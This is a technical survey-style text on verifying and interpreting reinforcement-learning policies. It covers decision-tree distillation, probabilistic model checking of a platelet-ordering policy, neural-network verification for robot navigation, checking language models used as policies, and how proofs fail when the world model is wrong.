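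The cart-pole tree tests one condition to choose between two actions. The proof that it keeps the pole up covers the first ten steps of a 200-step run, assumes the pole starts close to upright, and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at the target, beyond the pole just staying up. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect scores, so they distilled a new tree from a conventional controller. They proved that this tree settles from any start within 0.03 of the target on every measurement, again under approximate physics.

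### Playing as well and choosing the same actions

A tree can play as well as the network without choosing the same actions, and it can choose the same actions for different reasons. Claims that the tree matches the network's performance, actions or reasons therefore each need separate evidence.

For policies, researchers usually define fidelity as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which the copy with higher fidelity performs worse. That copy differs from the expert in a single state, where it misses the turn to the goal, and it receives no reward. The other copy goes the opposite way in almost every state but reaches a second goal with nearly as much reward as the first.

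In practice, too, a copy that agrees with the original policy more often can earn less. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simpler models to copy a network that played Lunar Lander. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which chooses actions using weighted sums of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. The network played fairly poorly, so choosing different actions could increase the return. Fidelity can also be high for trivial reasons. One of their networks took the same action throughout its games of Ms. Pac-Man, so every copy matched it.

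*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compared the scores of trees with up to 1,024 leaves to those of networks on ten control tasks. On most tasks, the tree and the network scored about the same. The trees did much worse with two simulated robots, a running one (5,023 against the network's 8,898) and a walking one (1,815 against 3,917), but better in Lunar Lander (233 against 149).

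A single fidelity figure also doesn't measure how serious the mismatches are. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report that a 199-node tree agreed with a network's top choice in 78.3% of test states, and that agreement on the top three choices was 99.9%. The mismatches hardly matter if the top three actions are about equally good, but they matter a great deal if one of them would overload a power line.

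### Choosing actions for the same reasons

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) trained an agent on a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then used VIPER to turn its policy into a tree. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

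They checked this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary networks that read the screen, although saliency maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's inputs, the agent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

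Given this finding, VIPER's Atari Pong tree may have relied on different information from the network it copied. The tree's inputs did not include the opponent's paddle, so it had to use the ball, but the network saw the whole screen and may have followed the opponent. If so, the two could still have chosen the same actions in almost every ordinary game, and no fidelity score from those games would have revealed the difference. To detect it, a tester would have to hide the opponent and compare them again.

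A readable policy can also depend on shortcuts. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested people and agents on simplified Atari games, including a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. People improved in 13 of 15 games. Tree-based agents held up better than most networks, but kept more than 70% of their performance in only nine of the games.

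### Measuring how readable a policy is

In a balanced tree with 769 nodes, a person can work out one action by answering about nine questions, but has to read all 384 questions to know the whole policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure these two kinds of effort separately, using computing time as a proxy for the first and file size for the second. They object to using the number of nodes alone, as Bastani and colleagues did, because a single decision uses only a few nodes.

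They distilled about 40,000 policies from existing networks into trees, linear formulas and very small networks. Before measuring a policy, they rewrote it as a plain Python program with every operation written out, a step they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score whatever their size, because the measurements mostly reflected the software that ran them.

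Trees were quicker to compute than small networks, but a small network could take less space. A small network gave the best compromise between score and readability in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong. None of the simple policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong.

Kohler and colleagues used no human participants, and support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Neither measure accounts for whether the inputs mean anything to a reader. The top question in one of Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pac-Man is whether feature 13, one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, is at most 0.81. Qian and colleagues also measured how quickly and accurately 50 people could work out a tree's actions, but someone can see that 6.81 is more than 0.81 without knowing what either number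 represents. Delfosse and colleagues could spot the Pong shortcut because their tree's questions were about distances between named objects.

Ringer and Tokic shorten trees by pruning the nodes that the policy visits least, and undo a removal if the average reward falls too far. In a version of Lunar Lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the network's reward, and one pruned to 32 leaves earned 78%. They check the reward because a rarely visited node may be crucial, but the check could miss a node that matters only in a rare emergency if no emergency occurs in the test runs. Pruning also creates a new policy, so any proof about the old one needs redoing. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, and say that this measure still needs to be validated in user studies.

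### When a proof about the tree covers the network

An operator who deploys the network instead of the tree can rely on a proof about the tree only if there is a known limit on how much the two can differ. In toy Pong, the solver found a failure in the tree that did not occur in the original network, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other failures.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to bridge this gap for teams of simulated drones. Their trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of decisions. Using a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of specified events, they found that five drones controlled by the trees had a 0.3% chance of a collision. They also proved that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the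 number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the trees and networks could disagree in no more than about one decision in 29,000.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and tested the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. The networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' rate. The results differed more for capturing all the targets in time, which the networks did in 48.2% of episodes and the trees in 43.8%. The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulation, which could have been run without the trees. Even for the trees, 0.3% is not a strict upper limit, because the calculation relied on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. Checking the neural policy directly,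 as in the platelet and robot cases below, avoids the errors introduced by copying it into a tree.

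## Proving what a policy will do: hospital platelet stocks and robot navigation

Software can also check a neural policy without first copying it into a tree. In the simplest case, the environment has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, and a tester can look up the policy's action in every state the policy can reach.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

Suppose each move in the corridor carries a 0.1 chance of a fatal slip. The agent always moves right, and an engineer wants the probability of a fall to be at most 0.1.

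An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a fixed policy makes every choice, only chance remains, and what is left is the induced Markov chain. Here it has four states: A, B, G and "fallen". If f(s) is the probability of a fall from state s, then

f(B) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

f(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × f(B) = 0.19

The policy just meets the limit from B but breaks it from A. No other policy would do better, since every route from A to G takes at least two moves, and an agent that wanders forever is certain to fall. The engineer has to change the floor or the limit.

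This kind of calculation is called probabilistic model checking. COOL-MC is a tool that applies it to trained policies. As Gross explains in *COOL-MC* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the finished chain to Storm, a model checker, which computes the probability of a stated event.

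The tool leaves out states that the policy never reaches. It doesn't look inside the network either, so the network's design hardly matters.

The user states the event in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for claims about chance and time. The engineer's requirement is P≤0.1(◇ fallen), where ◇ means "eventually". The user can add a step limit, such as "within 200 steps". The operator "until" means that one condition holds at every step until a second becomes true.

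### Ordering platelets

Gross applied COOL-MC to a model of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets, which some patients with cancer or serious bleeding need, last only about five days. If the bank orders too many, some expire, and if it orders too few, patients may go without.

Each unit of stock in the model represents four real units, and the maximum stock is 30. The state includes the day of the week, any pending order, and the number of units with each remaining shelf life from one to five days. On weekdays the policy orders up to 30 units, which arrive the next morning. It can't order at weekends. Demand is random, and its average ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The oldest platelets go out first. During training, the penalty for each unit of unmet demand was five times the penalty for each expired unit. The policy is a network with three hidden layers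 of 256 neurons.

The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain for stockouts has 5,209. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days.

| Event within 200 steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stock reaches zero | 2.9% |
| Stock reaches zero without first falling below 5 units | 1.5% |
| Stock reaches its maximum | 1.05% |

The policy would meet a 5% limit on stockouts, but if the risk stays about the same from month to month, it adds up to roughly 10% over a year. The second row shows that about half of the stockouts happen without a period of low stock that might have warned the staff.

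This MDP is small enough for Storm to solve. According to Gross, the optimal policy has a stockout risk of about 3 in ten billion, so the trained policy is about 90 million times riskier. This could not be seen from its average reward in training. Gross argues that the chain remains manageable in larger problems where the full MDP does not, but in those problems nobody would know how far the policy was from optimal.

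The two events are also narrower than their names suggest. If Tuesday's demand exceeds the stock, some patients go without platelets, but Tuesday's order arrives before the model records Wednesday's stock, so the recorded stock is above zero and the model doesn't count a stockout. It can count one only after a day without an order. Similarly, platelets can expire when the store is far from full. The training penalties do count unmet demand and expired units, so here the reward covers the real harms better than the verified properties do. Model checking takes the requirement as given, unlike the alignment tests for corridor robots.

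### What the explanations revealed

A probability doesn't explain why the policy orders what it does, so Gross combined model checking with four methods of explanation.

The first cuts one input off from the network, rebuilds the chain and recalculates the risk. The stockout risk rose from 2.9% to about 33% without the number of freshest units, and to about 29% without the number of units with four days left. The number of oldest units mattered most for overfilling, though cutting it off only raised that risk from 1.05% to about 1.4%. Cutting off the pending order changed nothing, which Gross takes as a sign that the policy learned to manage with the stock figures alone. A simpler explanation is that yesterday's order has always arrived by the time the policy places a new one, so this input adds no information.

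The second method shuffles the values of one input at a time among the states and labels each state with the input whose shuffling most often changes the order. In the starting state, this is the number of oldest units. The policy takes about 21 steps on average to reach a state where the number of units with three days left matters most. In a related study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the two methods agreed on the most important input, which ranked first in 93.4% of states.

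The third labels each state with the chosen order, so that Storm can compute how long each order size takes to appear. The policy never chooses some of the 31 sizes, and the paper gives their number as both six and seven. The policy first orders 19 units after an average of 400 million steps, or more than half a million years, so no ordinary simulation would have found this.

Finally, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6. This changed the policy's action in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the stockout risk only fell from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the policy orders 14 units when the hospital already has plenty in stock. That may be right, but those states could account for much less than 11.8% of the days, and even an order of 6 prevents what the model counts as a stockout the next morning.

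### A robot with an obstacle ahead

COOL-MC can query every reachable state because stock comes in whole units. A robot's distance sensors give continuous readings, so a tester cannot try them all. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods that check a whole region of inputs at once.

In their example, a network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The rule is "never drive forward when an obstacle is ahead". To make it precise, the tester defines two sets:

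- X contains all inputs in which the front sensor shows an obstacle within collision distance and the robot has room to turn.
- Y contains all outputs in which "forward" scores at least as high as both turns.

The rule holds if no input in X produces an output in Y.

One approach is to search for a counterexample. A solver treats the network's weights, X and Y as a set of constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the engineer can replay that situation. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds throughout X. The search is hard because each neuron typically outputs either zero or its weighted input, whichever is larger. With two cases per neuron, even 32 neurons have more than four billion combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying them, but in the worst case the search time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

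Bound propagation avoids the search. It takes the range of each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output. Suppose x gives the direction of the target, from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), and a very small network computes

m = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 0.4

where m is how far the better turn's score exceeds the score for driving forward. The robot obeys the rule if m is positive. In fact m is always 0.6, but bound propagation treats the first two terms separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so m appears to lie between −0.4 and 1.6. The range contains safe and unsafe values, which decides nothing.

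The remedy is to split the region and try again. The table also shows a faulty network, which subtracts 1.8 instead of 0.4.

| Network | Range of x | Bounds on m | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.6 | Undecided |
| Sound | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 | Every input is safe |
| Sound | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.1 | Every input is safe |
| Faulty | 0 to 1 | −1.8 to 0.2 | Undecided |
| Faulty | 0 to 0.5 | −1.3 to −0.3 | Every input is unsafe |

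If the bounds are wholly safe, they prove the rule for that region, and if wholly unsafe, they refute it. Mixed bounds are inconclusive because the calculated range is usually wider than the true one. Splitting the region into smaller pieces works well with one input, but with nine, halving every input's range once makes 512 pieces, and halving them again makes 262,144. Modern tools therefore use tighter bounds and choose carefully what to split. On the robot-control benchmarks in the survey, these tools scaled better than exact solvers.

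### 780 robots that had passed their training

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) searched for counterexamples in policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. Each policy was a neural network with two layers of 16 neurons and nine inputs: seven distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target. The researchers trained 780 policies, each of which reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training.

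For 699 of the policies, the solver found a situation in which the robot would drive straight into an obstacle it could have avoided. When the researchers added obstacles slightly to the left or right, 752 policies failed at least one of the three checks. Experiments on a real robot confirmed that the policies the solver picked out were flawed. A faster method, which follows the network's gradients towards bad behaviour, found a third fewer collisions (1,421 against the solver's 2,126) and can't prove that none exist.

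A policy can succeed 96% of the time and still fail such a check, because a single bad input is enough to fail it. The counterexample doesn't show how often the robot would meet that input. Some newer methods therefore map the whole unsafe part of the region. Marzari and colleagues report that in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method covered 90.5% of the unsafe part in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The probability of an accident depends on where the robot goes as well as on the size of the unsafe part.

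### Why safe steps don't make a safe run

Small risks add up over a run. In the corridor with fatal slips, every move meets a risk limit of 0.1, but the two moves from A to G have a combined risk of 0.19. If the goal were 20 moves away, the total risk would be 0.88.

A run can also fail without any single bad step. For example, a robot that keeps alternating between left and right turns avoids collisions but never reaches its destination. Amir and colleagues checked for such loops by putting several copies of the network into one query. They spaced the sensors 30 degrees apart because the robot turns 30 degrees at a time. After a turn, six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new, so the solver can't return a loop in which obstacles appear or vanish between steps.

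Of the 780 policies, 619 could get stuck alternating between left and right. Checking for this involved two steps and usually took minutes, while one-step checks usually took seconds. Checking whether a robot could spin in a full circle involved 12 steps and usually took hours, and many of those queries hit the 12-hour limit. Only two policies passed all six checks, and one of them needed obstacles to be twice as far away as the other did before it would move forward.

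More general multi-step methods combine the network with a model of how the robot moves. They start from a set of possible positions, bound the actions the network could take there, and compute a set that contains every possible next position. They repeat this for each step and check that no set includes a collision. Each set is somewhat too large, and the excess compounds because the next set is computed from it. If every step made the set 10% wider than necessary, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. The tester can split the starting set to keep the bounds tight, but this requires many more calculations.

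In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that a model racing car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls of a hallway for seven seconds, including one right-angle turn. The car steers using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. For most controllers, they had to divide a starting area 20 centimetres wide into strips of half a centimetre or less, and each strip took more than an hour to check. Their tool could handle about 40 lidar rays, while a full scan has 1,081. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time. Most of the rest was spent modelling what the lidar would measure, since each ray might hit one of several walls.

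A different approach is to look for a collision-free set of states that the policy can never leave. If every action the policy takes inside the set leads to a state in the set, then checking a single step rules out collisions in runs of any length that start in it. Control theorists call a function that defines such a set a barrier function. Barrier functions are hard to find, and engineers who train a second network to represent one have to verify that network too.

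### Language models as policies

Language models are far too large for most of these tools. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tools only handle fairly shallow networks with simple neurons, although work on transformers, the design behind language models, has begun. COOL-MC doesn't have this problem because it only uses the actions the network outputs.

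Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used the tool to check five small open models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In each state, the tool sends the model a prompt that describes the situation and requests a decision, and converts the answer into an action. It then builds the chain as before. The table gives the probability of failure.

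| Task | Failure | Language models | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Runs out of fuel | 0 for two, 1 for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Falls into the water | 0.96 to 0.98 for four, 0 for one | 0.18 |
| Stock market | Goes bankrupt | 0 for three, 0.15 for one, one unfinished | 0 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice on a four-by-four grid. Mistral, the only model that never fell in, could reach just four cells, but the shortest route to the goal has seven. Its results fit a model that keeps pushing against the top wall and slides back and forth along the top row. This behavior is safe but can't reach the goal, so a safety property needs to be paired with one that requires progress.

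These guarantees cover the language model together with its prompt, the software that reads its answers and a fixed random seed. With a different seed, the model might choose differently. The method also requires a model that keeps no memory between moves. It is slow, and one small reasoning model needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same logic to the text that a model generates.

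In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model reads a formal description of the task and writes every weight of a small policy network that chooses the actions. Storm then checks the network. If it fails, the language model gets the calculated probability and some of the network's decisions, and tries again. Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, were tested in 18 runs covering Frozen Lake, the stock market and a taxi task with two jobs. In every run, the first attempt produced a network with the best possible probability of success.

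Storm had verified six networks for two taxi jobs, but when Gross added a third job, two of the networks were certain to fail. The original proof covered the taxi's behaviour only up to the end of the second job. In another run, the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger on low fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, yet it met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Evidently, most of the corrections were in states the taxi never visits, and at least one new mistake was on its route. One round of feedback from Storm fixed the problem.

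### When the model of the world is wrong

Every proof in this section is about a model of the environment. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) distinguishes such guarantees from those that hold in operation. The latter require further assumptions, such as that conditions in use resemble the data used to build the model.

Ivanov and colleagues tested 12 controllers on a racing car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Their tool had verified seven of the controllers and failed to reach a result for the other five. Each controller made ten runs with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unaltered.

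| Controllers | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the ordinary hallway, one verified controller drove safely in none of its ten runs, and another in only two. When a laser beam bounced off a shiny surface, the lidar registered open space, an error the model didn't include. The researchers say that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour once the reflective surfaces were covered. But the controllers without a proof did just as well under those conditions, so the proofs added little to what a few test drives would have shown.

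The platelet model has similar gaps. Its demand figures come from one blood bank, and Gross warns that the results may not transfer to others. It also assumes demand never exceeds 20 units a day. Without that limit, the same distribution would put demand above 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. Not all of those days would cause a shortage, but they are common enough to make a risk of 3 in ten billion meaningless for a real blood bank. The 2.9% figure is less sensitive to such rare days, though it would change if average demand did.

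One response is to improve the model. In a later study of the same kind of car, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), researchers learned a model of the lidar's errors from real scans. Simulations using this model had about as many crashes as the real car. The researchers then proved that one controller could make the turn safely under the modeled errors.

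A tester can also check a range of models instead of one. If the tester knows only that the chance of a slip in the corridor lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the risk from A lies between 0.10 and 0.28. Provided the range is right, the risk stays below a limit of 0.3 whatever the exact chance of a slip.

Other approaches give up certainty. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to replace strong guarantees with probabilistic ones, which need fewer assumptions and work with more complex systems. A claim such as "safe with probability 0.99" can allow for bad sensor readings that would make an absolute proof impossible. But someone has to estimate how often those readings occur, and the estimate may be wrong in a different hallway.

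Checking a proof's assumptions during use depends less on predicting conditions than other approaches do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes that designers identify the assumptions behind a guarantee and choose ones that the system can monitor as it runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption still holds and combine the results. If a proof needs two assumptions and each holds with probability 0.95, the chance that both hold could be as low as 0.9.

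A monitor can also check actions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a method that turns a proof about a simple set of safe actions into a formula for checking any controller, even a black box. For a car approaching an obstacle, the formula might require that the car can't reach the obstacle before the next check. If the obstacle is 2 metres away and the monitor checks every half second, any speed below 4 metres per second passes. For robot navigation, *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) maps the states in which a policy is likely to collide, treats the remaining states as safe, and filters the policy's actions to keep the robot in them.

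These checks also have weak points. A monitor that relies on the same lidar as the controller would also register a shiny wall as open space. The system also needs a safe action to take when the monitor raises an alarm. A slow robot can stop, but a blood bank that notices a surge in demand can't get more platelets before the next morning.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects to training a policy first and verifying it later, because the environment and the agent's goals may keep changing. In his proposal, the agent keeps measuring how well its world model matches reality, and the guarantee covers only the parts where the match is good. For example, a warehouse robot might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified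 until the robot had collected more data. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and under its proposal the robot would still have to collect that data near the forklifts.
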